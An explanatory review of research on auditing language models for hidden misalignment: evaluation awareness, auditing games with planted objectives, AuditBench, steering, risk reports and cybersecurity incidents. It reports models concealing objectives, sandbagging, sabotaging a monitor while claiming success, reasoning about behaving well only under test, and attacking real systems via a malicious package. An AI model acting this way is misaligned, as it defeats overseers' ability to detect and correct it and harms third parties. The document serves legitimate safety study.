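- **Tests and real use.** The NLA flagged 2 of 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Readings were above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.
- **More realistic tests.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. An exam question in chemistry became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.
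- **Steering.** They built vectors from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a similar prompt that did not. Adding these raised the readings on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting them lowered the readings.

The readings followed these changes, so the describer was not inventing its references to tests at random. But a describer that merely recognised exam-like text would also have produced more alarms on evaluations than on customer conversations, and fewer after the rewriting. A model can represent that a question looks like an exam without believing that anyone is testing it. The researchers tried to make the judge ignore descriptions that mentioned only a task's format, but found this difficult.

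Steering helps here because the prompt stays the same. However, it adds a representation of being tested directly to the activations. The describer should detect that representation whether or not the model has it without steering.

The size of a reading is also hard to interpret. If each description has a probability *p* of mentioning a test, and the descriptions are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript is

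$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

This is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%, and about 39% when *p* is 1%. Taking more descriptions would raise both figures without any change in the model. The noise floor is also uncertain, because two alarms in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a reading just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

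A low reading doesn't show that the model is unaware of being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it. The model's remarks took up a small part of a long response, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss them. Even the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test.

Asking the model whether it had been in a test would be simpler, but the question might prompt it to notice clues it had overlooked, and a deceptive model might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA may report honestly even when the model would not, because the NLA is rewarded in training for describing activations fully. They have not shown this for a model that is trying to deceive.

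Evaluation awareness is also unusually easy to check indirectly, because researchers know how to make a test more or less obvious. If a model had a hidden goal that nobody suspected, they would not know what to change or whether the readings should rise or fall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tried NLAs on a model in which other researchers had planted a hidden objective, so they could compare the findings with a known answer.

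## Auditing games: testing tools on planted flaws

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. Because the first team planted the flaw, it knows what the investigators should find. The investigators understand the model well enough if they can name the flaw, even if they can't explain how the model produces it. A tool that often misleads them can still be useful if it also gives them a correct lead that they can check.

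This avoids part of the labelling problem that affects lie detectors, because researchers can often score an investigator without knowing what the model believes. If the investigator reports that a model flatters its users, researchers can check this by testing the model on many prompts. A hidden aim is harder to verify, since the model may have learned a set of habits with no aim behind them. Researchers can also run the same game with and without a particular tool, and the difference in success is the tool's uplift.

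### A hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known auditing game, which was run at Anthropic. The researchers trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Because of these errors, a chatbot can learn to give answers that score well without being good.

The researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. These included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and a more harmful one against telling users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal why. They held out the other five to test whether it had learned the general aim or only 47 separate habits. In a later version built on the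 open model Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic took the results of such tests as evidence that the model had internalised the objective. That version also withstood attempts to expose the objective through conversation.

Four human teams investigated the original model. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective. Because these teams had access to both the internals and the data, the result doesn't show how much either contributed, and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. A team also can't play the same game twice, because it would already know the answer.

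Language-model agents don't have this limitation, since researchers can start each run from scratch. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

Those agents relied heavily on the training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the fictional study. The SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would be little help in auditing a model whose misalignment didn't come from any particular document.

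### Finding the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again in 2026, this time training both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text only. Anthropic reports that an agent with the NLA but no access to the model's training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the NLA, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

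In a typical successful run, the agent asked for something like a recipe and noticed the chocolate. It then read NLA descriptions of the activations across the answer. Some identified the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases, and a few named the Oxford study. The NLA was not trained on the fictional documents itself, but it began as a copy of the model under study, which had been trained on them. Training the NLA to describe activations seems to have elicited that information. This is a legitimate advantage, because an auditor could build an NLA from a real model in the same way.

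The SAE revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, but it helped them see what the habits had in common.

The choice of layer made this game easier than a real audit. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific habits but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and training an NLA for each of several layers would take a lot of compute.

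The scoring also changed. An agent won if its report established that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. The original grader undervalued evidence from the model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to credit it, then adjusted the grader until it agreed with their own marks on 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but it and the use of a different agent make comparisons with the 13% from 2025 unreliable.

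A success rate of 12% to 15% also means that most runs failed. Running more agents helps, up to a point. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1-(1-0.13)^{10} \approx 75\%$$

However, somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among ten, and agents built on the same model probably share blind spots.

More information didn't always help the agents either. Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search data from every stage. The agents assumed that misalignment begins in the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it. With only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

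### AuditBench

A tool may find the planted flaw in one model only because it suits that model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 different hidden behaviours. One model always flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another recommends against AI regulation when someone asks about specific legislation.

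The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Both kinds often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method had them imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other, called KTO, also penalised confessions and worked better. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

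The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool, so each success rate below comes from 896 runs.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
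|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All but the last are black-box methods. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's answer. These three tools did no better than chat alone when the agent had to think of its own inputs, but they became useful when a second language model generated varied inputs and returned all the results.

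User sampling worked well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent checked how the model treated people from different companies. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped.

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which shows which words an activation makes most likely. Their average effect depended on how the researchers trained the model.

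| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 points |

If the benchmark had included only the models in the first row, white-box tools would have seemed generally helpful. Even on those models, the best black-box tool, text completion with generated prompts, did much better. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs, presumably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce their contents when it continues a document. On models trained with demonstrations and KTO, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 made the agent worse.

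These averages include some successes. On one version of the model opposed to AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent started asking about AI policy and noticed the bias in the answers. Black-box tools did at least as well here too, and with each of the best two the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

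### When good evidence doesn't help

A tool can reveal the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They had developed their tools with quick tests of whether the output contained useful information about the planted behaviour, but tools that did well on these tests did not always make investigations more successful.

Part of the gap came from agents using their tools poorly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often started the model's answer with words it would probably have written anyway.

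Noisy tools also distracted the agents from better methods. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without them almost never raised. Steering towards honesty made some models claim misalignment they didn't have, and the agents investigated these false confessions.

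Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One planted model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint for anyone who already suspects cheating. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The same problem occurred with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described how another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for flattery.

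A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak investigator as well as a weak tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a better investigator might have learned more from the same features. A developer comparing tools should probably repeat the test with the investigator it plans to use.

The gap is also a reason to score tools by what investigators achieve with them. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes that the job of auditing researchers is to build tools that improve agents' performance on a standard set of tests. In a reply, Richard Ngo objects that great science comes from new concepts, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. His objection matters most for flaws that nobody yet knows how to describe, because researchers can't plant them. But without a score, researchers could easily have assumed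 that a tool was useful because its output was informative. The two positions are compatible if researchers use the score to reject tools that don't help, and look elsewhere for new ideas about what might go wrong.

### Traces of narrow training

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find with white-box tools. Researchers usually create a model organism by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further, on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed on 33 model organisms that this training leaves marks even on activations unrelated to the planted behaviour.

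They ran each model and its original on the same 10,000 passages of random web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_i)\Big)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a passage, *j* is the token's position and *N* is 10,000. Translating this average into words produced tokens such as "Culinary". When the researchers steered the model with it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about a cake-baking method. This suggests that fine-tuning on false facts about baking changed the model even when it wasn't discussing baking, since otherwise the average would contain little about cakes.

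The researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send each model five prompts. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on details. The agent with the differences scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of organisms, compared with 1% for the other agent.

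Overfitting seems to be the cause. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by becoming biased towards cakes in every context. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the bias by replacing each activation's component along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the corresponding component from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the bias had been hurting predictions on other subjects.

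Training that turns a model into a general chatbot left few or no traces. An auditor who does well by reading such traces in a model organism may therefore find nothing similar in a model whose flaw emerged from varied training. When the researchers mixed the narrow examples with an equal amount of ordinary text, the traces shrank, and on average their agents could no longer identify more than the general subject. In some models, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs the researchers were trying to plant.

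### The same behaviour, harder to read

Differences in how often models show their planted behaviour could explain some of these results, since a behaviour that appears more often is easier to catch. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to rule this out with 61 models built on two small open models. They planted three harmless quirks: false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that its versions showed it at similar rates, nearly all within six percentage points of a reference version.

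The versions still differed greatly in how easily white-box tools revealed the quirk. An investigator reading an activation oracle's answers identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the models, but 10.8% of the time for a more realistic kind of model. To make this kind, the researchers reran a stage of the original chatbot training in which a model learns to prefer better answers to worse ones, and altered some of the examples to favour the quirk. The model therefore learned the quirk along with everything else in that stage, as it might if the developer's own data contained the bias.

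The researchers trained another 96 models on the answers of models that already had a quirk, a technique called distillation. The new models showed the quirk about as often as the models they had learned from, but the average auditing success rate was only 16.3%. One possible reason is that the original fine-tuning examples had an unnatural style, which left a signature in the models trained on them. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers would pick up the quirk without the signature.

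No simple training recipe consistently made quirks harder to read. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had reduced the traces in the earlier study, but here it made the activation oracle less successful in two of eight comparisons, more successful in two, and about equally successful in four. The earlier study hadn't held the strength of the behaviour constant, so some of that reduction may have come from weaker planted beliefs. Regenerating the training examples for the submarine quirk in a different way also changed how readable the quirk was. Shuffling the order of the examples made little difference, so ordinary randomness in training probably doesn't explain the variation.

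The study used models with only about a billion weights, and a quirk such as a fondness for Italian food is very unlike a plan to deceive someone. Success rates may be quite different for large models. But the result still undermines a common way of testing tools, in which researchers train several quirks into a model by one method and treat the average score as a measure of the tool. Szablewski and colleagues recommend varying the training method as well, and reporting how strongly each model shows its quirk.

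### Building more realistic models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, try to explain some of this variation. They noticed that training a model to have a flaw can damage it in other ways. Two of the models trained to hold false beliefs about baking expressed them equally often, about 71% of the time, but in ordinary conversation one answered normally and the other repeated itself. Researchers may learn little about models that a company would deploy from experiments on the damaged model.

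They propose three criteria for a model organism:

1. It shows the planted behaviour when it should, and rarely otherwise. A model meant to underdose Asian patients shouldn't recommend low doses to everyone.
2. It keeps the abilities of the original model, measured by tests of knowledge and conversation.
3. Its written reasoning and activations look natural, so that a judge can't easily tell its reasoning from the original's, and the activation differences described above don't give the behaviour away.

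Most earlier studies had measured the first of these, but few had measured all three. Wang and colleagues tested several training methods by planting biases in a model that answers medical questions. Training the model to prefer the biased answer to an alternative did less damage than training it to imitate the biased answer. They advise against routinely mixing general conversations into the training data, because this changed how the models wrote. With one such dataset, 11.1% of the models' reasoning was in bullet-point lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Mixing was also unnecessary, because their unmixed models already had almost no readable traces.

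Their other suggestion is to move the trained model part of the way back towards the original by averaging their weights:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

At *q* = 1 this is the trained model, and at *q* = 0 it is the original. For one model with a bias about patients' ages, reducing *q* to 0.8 left the bias at full strength, but at 0.6 and below it was too weak to count as planted. As *q* fell, the model regained medical accuracy and its reasoning looked more natural. A researcher can therefore undo some of the damage from training with almost no downside, although the best value of *q* will probably differ between models.

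More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* study, those that had kept more of their original knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens. Among the medical models, those that were more accurate showed more visible evidence of a racial bias, while those that were better at conversation showed less visible evidence of a gender bias. Narrow training may make a flaw easier to read by leaving traces, and harder to read by damaging the model's ability to represent or express it. These results are correlations, so they don't show that making a model more realistic would change how easy it is to audit. Wang and colleagues also warn that researchers could train for high scores on the three criteria without making their models more realistic.

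### Games with innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent for always suspecting one. A real auditor needs to know how often a method would flag a harmless model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, based a game on Anthropic's pre-release audits. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and included two harmless versions without this training. A human researcher had two hours to classify all five using the results of an automated testing agent. He got all five right, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being a saboteur and each harmless model a probability below 50%.

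The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit and almost always flagged sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But the sabotage no longer stood out once the agent averaged its scores and wrote its overall report, because even the harmless models misbehaved in various ways. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. This was easier because the saboteurs didn't hide what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

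False alarms were also a problem in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. An investigator can test for sandbagging by trying to improve a model's performance and checking whether it suddenly gets better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that harmless models sometimes improved too, so an investigator relying on this test would have wrongly accused some of them.

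### What a win allows researchers to conclude

A win in an auditing game supports a claim about a particular combination of investigator, tool, access and planted flaw. The NLA result, for example, is evidence that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 can sometimes find the reward-model objective without seeing training data, if it has an NLA trained at a suitable layer. It doesn't show how often the same agent would find a different hidden objective, or the same objective in a model trained by another method.

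AuditBench's 896 runs per tool make its averages precise, but they cover only 14 behaviours, four training recipes and one original model. A tool that helps across all four recipes would be a better candidate for real audits than one with a higher average that comes entirely from the models trained on documents. Tests on flaws that nobody planted would be more informative, but it would again be hard to know the right answer.

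A tool's failure to find a planted flaw can also be informative. If it misses a flaw that narrow training has made easy to read, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtler one. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should check that the model isn't damaged, because damage might have hidden the flaw.

The strongest practical conclusion is that a tool can be good enough to generate leads. An agent that suspects a model of opposing AI regulation can test this by asking the model about ten bills. The finding then rests on the model's answers, so it matters little whether the SAE feature label that prompted the question was accurate. An investigator who finds nothing has no such check. She can't use the 58% success rate of AuditBench's best tool to estimate how likely she was to miss a flaw in a real model, because nobody knows how closely the planted flaws resemble those that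 ordinary training produces.

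## Finding a problem and showing that there is none

"Detecting misalignment" can mean finding a particular flaw in a model or concluding that it has no serious flaw. A partial tool can be enough to find a flaw, because other people can check the finding. For example, a natural language autoencoder led researchers to the faulty training data that caused Claude's replies in Russian. That data would have been there even if the autoencoder had been wrong about everything else. To conclude that a model has no serious flaw, an auditor also has to know how often her tools would miss one.

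A metal detector has the same limitation. Someone who digs up a ring on a beach can be sure of it without knowing anything about the detector. To rule out a ring after finding nothing, she must know how deep the detector reaches and how much of the beach she covered.

### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios in which it could gain something by misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the new model also remarked more than 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test. The result was hard to interpret because the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

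The researchers therefore tried to suppress this recognition. They collected 14 vectors that seemed to represent it. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and another an ordinary conversation. They then subtracted a vector from the model's activations at every token and ran the scenarios again.

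All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. With most of them, the rate of misaligned actions was either zero or between 1% and 5%. The highest rate was 8–9%.

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays a company's assistant that has been leaking the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, but a maintenance window lets it delete the incriminating files without leaving a log. The model normally refused to delete anything. When the researchers steered it away from the vector representing being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its original refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to its good behaviour.

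### What the 8% measures

Customers rarely give Sonnet 4.5 a chance to destroy evidence, so the 8% doesn't estimate how often it misbehaves for them. The figure is also the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent. Both choices tend to raise the figure. Even without them, eight misaligned answers out of 100 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

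The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the number of misaligned answers from zero to one or a few. In a test about financial crimes, the number stayed at zero with every vector used.

Steering could itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. Anthropic tested the simplest version of this possibility by steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. None produced a misaligned action, so strong steering alone isn't enough to make the model misbehave. However, the control is weaker evidence about the four vectors built from prompts, because their strengths varied and the control matched only the strength of the SAE features.

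A vector can also change more than its label suggests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a vector that came from a narrow task but made several models misbehave broadly. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering with vectors for traits such as openness, which have no explicit connection to refusing harmful requests, can still interfere with a model's safety behaviour. In Sonnet 4.5, the "fake or suspicious content" feature might help the model notice both tests and dubious requests from real people. If so, suppressing it would make the model less wary in general, without revealing how it acts when it thinks a situation is real.

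Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In longer, multi-turn tests, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. In the file-deletion scenario, it didn't reason about the deletion at all, which was unusual for a misaligned answer. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning. It thought it less likely that its vectors mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, because neither the prompts nor the feature labels referred to good or bad conduct. A more informative control would have used features with a clear but unrelated meaning, such as politeness or caution.

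The unsteered model also provides some evidence. The researchers took 1,000 answers from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and looked at the four features that had become more active in tests of misalignment during training. Even among answers that never mentioned a test, the activity of these features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, though they explain little of the variation.

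Together, the experiments give good evidence that the score of zero depended partly on the model recognising tests. They don't establish what the score would have been if it hadn't recognised them, or that the model was scheming. As Anthropic points out, noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles. Anthropic treated the result as a reason to build more realistic tests, which was justified whether the true score was 2% or 15%.

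The experiments would have been much less useful if steering had changed nothing, because the researchers could not have told whether the model was well behaved or they had chosen the wrong vectors. One way to find out how often steering works is to try it on models known to behave differently in tests and in use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several such models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) said that such work gives some support to the method, but that the company had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose this kind of misalignment in its own audits.

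### The arithmetic of a clean audit

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has a serious flaw, and her audit would find such a flaw with probability *d*. Suppose also that she never reports a flaw that isn't there, because she checks every lead. The audit can come back clean in two ways. The model may have a flaw that she missed, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or it may have no flaw, which has probability 1 − *p*. After a clean audit, the probability of a flaw is therefore

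$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

The table shows the results for a model that she initially gave a 10% chance of having a flaw. The 10% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. Two of the detection rates come from AuditBench, where an agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58% of the time with the best tool.

| Detection rate | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit |
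|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% |
| 35.5% | 6.7% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 91% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If the auditor finds a flaw and confirms it, the probability that the model has one rises to 100%, whatever the detection rate. A tool that works 1% of the time can therefore show that a model has a flaw, but when it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw barely falls.

Repeating the audit helps if each attempt has an independent chance of finding a flaw. Three clean audits at a detection rate of 58% would bring the 10% probability of a flaw down to about 0.8%. But audits often miss the same flaws. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of flaw, and the auditor usually finds the first but never the second. No number of clean audits can then bring the probability below about 5%, because every one of them would miss the second kind.

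Nobody knows the detection rate for real flaws. To measure it, researchers would need models with real flaws, including flaws that auditors had missed. The flaws they know about are mostly the ones somebody found, so a detection rate based on them would be too high. Planted flaws avoid this bias but may not resemble real ones. The 10% is also a guess, and two people who start from different guesses may agree about an audit and still disagree about the model.

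### Testing Anthropic's audits

Developers can at least measure how often their audits catch particular kinds of planted flaw. Treutlein and colleagues designed their January 2026 saboteur test to support Anthropic's claim that its audits would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. A researcher working with an automated agent identified all three saboteur models and cleared both harmless ones.

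In one of the incriminating transcripts, which shows obvious sabotage, the auditing agent asked the model to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. The model's fix was to empty the lists of patterns that the service used to recognise deception and self-preservation, and it then reported success. Some of the sabotaging models were harder to catch by chance, because they committed obvious sabotage in fewer than 1% of ordinary customers' coding tasks, but the agent still constructed situations in which they did.

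The audit caught all three saboteurs, but an audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The result also covers only saboteurs that had not been trained in concealment. One of them wrote, where the auditor could read it, that it might be in a test and that behaving well might earn it more freedom to do damage later. A model that did not write down such reasoning, or whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes, would be harder to catch. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit would detect a current Claude model that was *overtly* trying to sabotage Anthropic.

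In a later exercise, Anthropic trained a model to introduce bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic reports that its audit did not detect this model, but that its monitoring of models in use caught the harmful behaviour and its tools for checking training data flagged the examples that had taught it. This was the fourth such exercise. Anthropic counts the first three as successes, although in one of them the automated audit found only seven of ten planted quirks. The audits have a good record on flaws that appear in the situations they cover, but that record gives no reason to expect them to find flaws that appear only in other situations.

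### How the risk reports weigh the evidence

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue for a conclusion about absence, namely that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on harmful aims. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 rated this risk "very low but not negligible". It says that the company doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive answer by studying the model in isolation. The argument instead combines several kinds of evidence:

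- Similar earlier models had been in wide use without showing signs of consistent harmful goals.
- The company saw little in the training process that would reward such goals.
- Simulated scenarios, real use and outside testing turned up no evidence of them.
- Opus 4.6 didn't seem capable enough to hide them. When researchers told it to complete a secret task under monitoring, it succeeded only 18% of the time. It also got dates wrong and deleted files by accident, and a model that careless would probably give itself away over many tests.

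Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on the model. Anthropic thought this work would probably have caught *coherent* misalignment, in which a model has the same harmful goals across a wide range of situations. It did not expect the work to catch *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in certain situations, unless the researchers happened to study those situations. These are judgements by people who know the methods well, but nobody has measured how often the methods catch either kind of misalignment.

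The April update, on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, raised the risk estimate to "very low, but higher than for previous models". To deal with evaluation awareness, Anthropic relied mainly on records of its own staff using the model for real work, because these show how the model behaves outside tests. Steering against awareness of tests was secondary, and the company had not used it in its most realistic tests. Employees rarely put the model in extreme or hostile situations, so the records reveal little about its behaviour there. But real use did reveal problems that an earlier check had missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour alignment review.

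Anthropic's August report sets out the argument more formally. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, says its central claim is that models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. Many of the report's other claims depend on this one, because their evidence that a type of misalignment is rare is that nobody has observed it. The guide sums up this reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence".

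That reasoning is sound as far as it goes. In the formula, any detection rate above zero makes a clean result some evidence that there is no problem, and a high rate makes it strong evidence. But the argument for a high rate depends on models being bad at concealment, which may not last. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report was less confident about a new internal model than earlier reports had been about theirs, because the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If developers can no longer tell how capable a model is, they will find it harder to argue that it can't hide something.

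### The incidents that the audits missed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching transcripts of past tests, and it later found a fourth, from January. In each case, the model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

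In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Auditors had seen milder versions of the same habits, which the company calls recklessness and biased reasoning. But they had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. When researchers later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, so the behaviour was easy to find with the right test.

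Explaining the incident was difficult even with a full record of what the model had written. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the reason for the attack. Anthropic later said it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion from the model's own statements. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript with increasingly clear evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Analyses of its activations "weakly suggested" that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state or were more confident than that state. The restarts, a black-box experiment, thus provided the strongest evidence, and interpretability added weaker support.

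The same asymmetry affected the search for further incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a group that also turned out to have had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that group. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which an initial filter selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is a useful check on the method, because a search that missed known cases could hardly rule out unknown ones, but it is a weak check because the incidents that earlier searches found may be the easiest to find.

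The incidents are consistent with the February report's main conclusion. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to avoid oversight, and the report had warned that misalignment confined to unfamiliar situations might go unnoticed. But the incidents show that such misalignment can cause real damage. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

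### Two views from 2025

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that interpretability would become something like a reliable MRI scan for AI models. He wrote that developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, only by trying it. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

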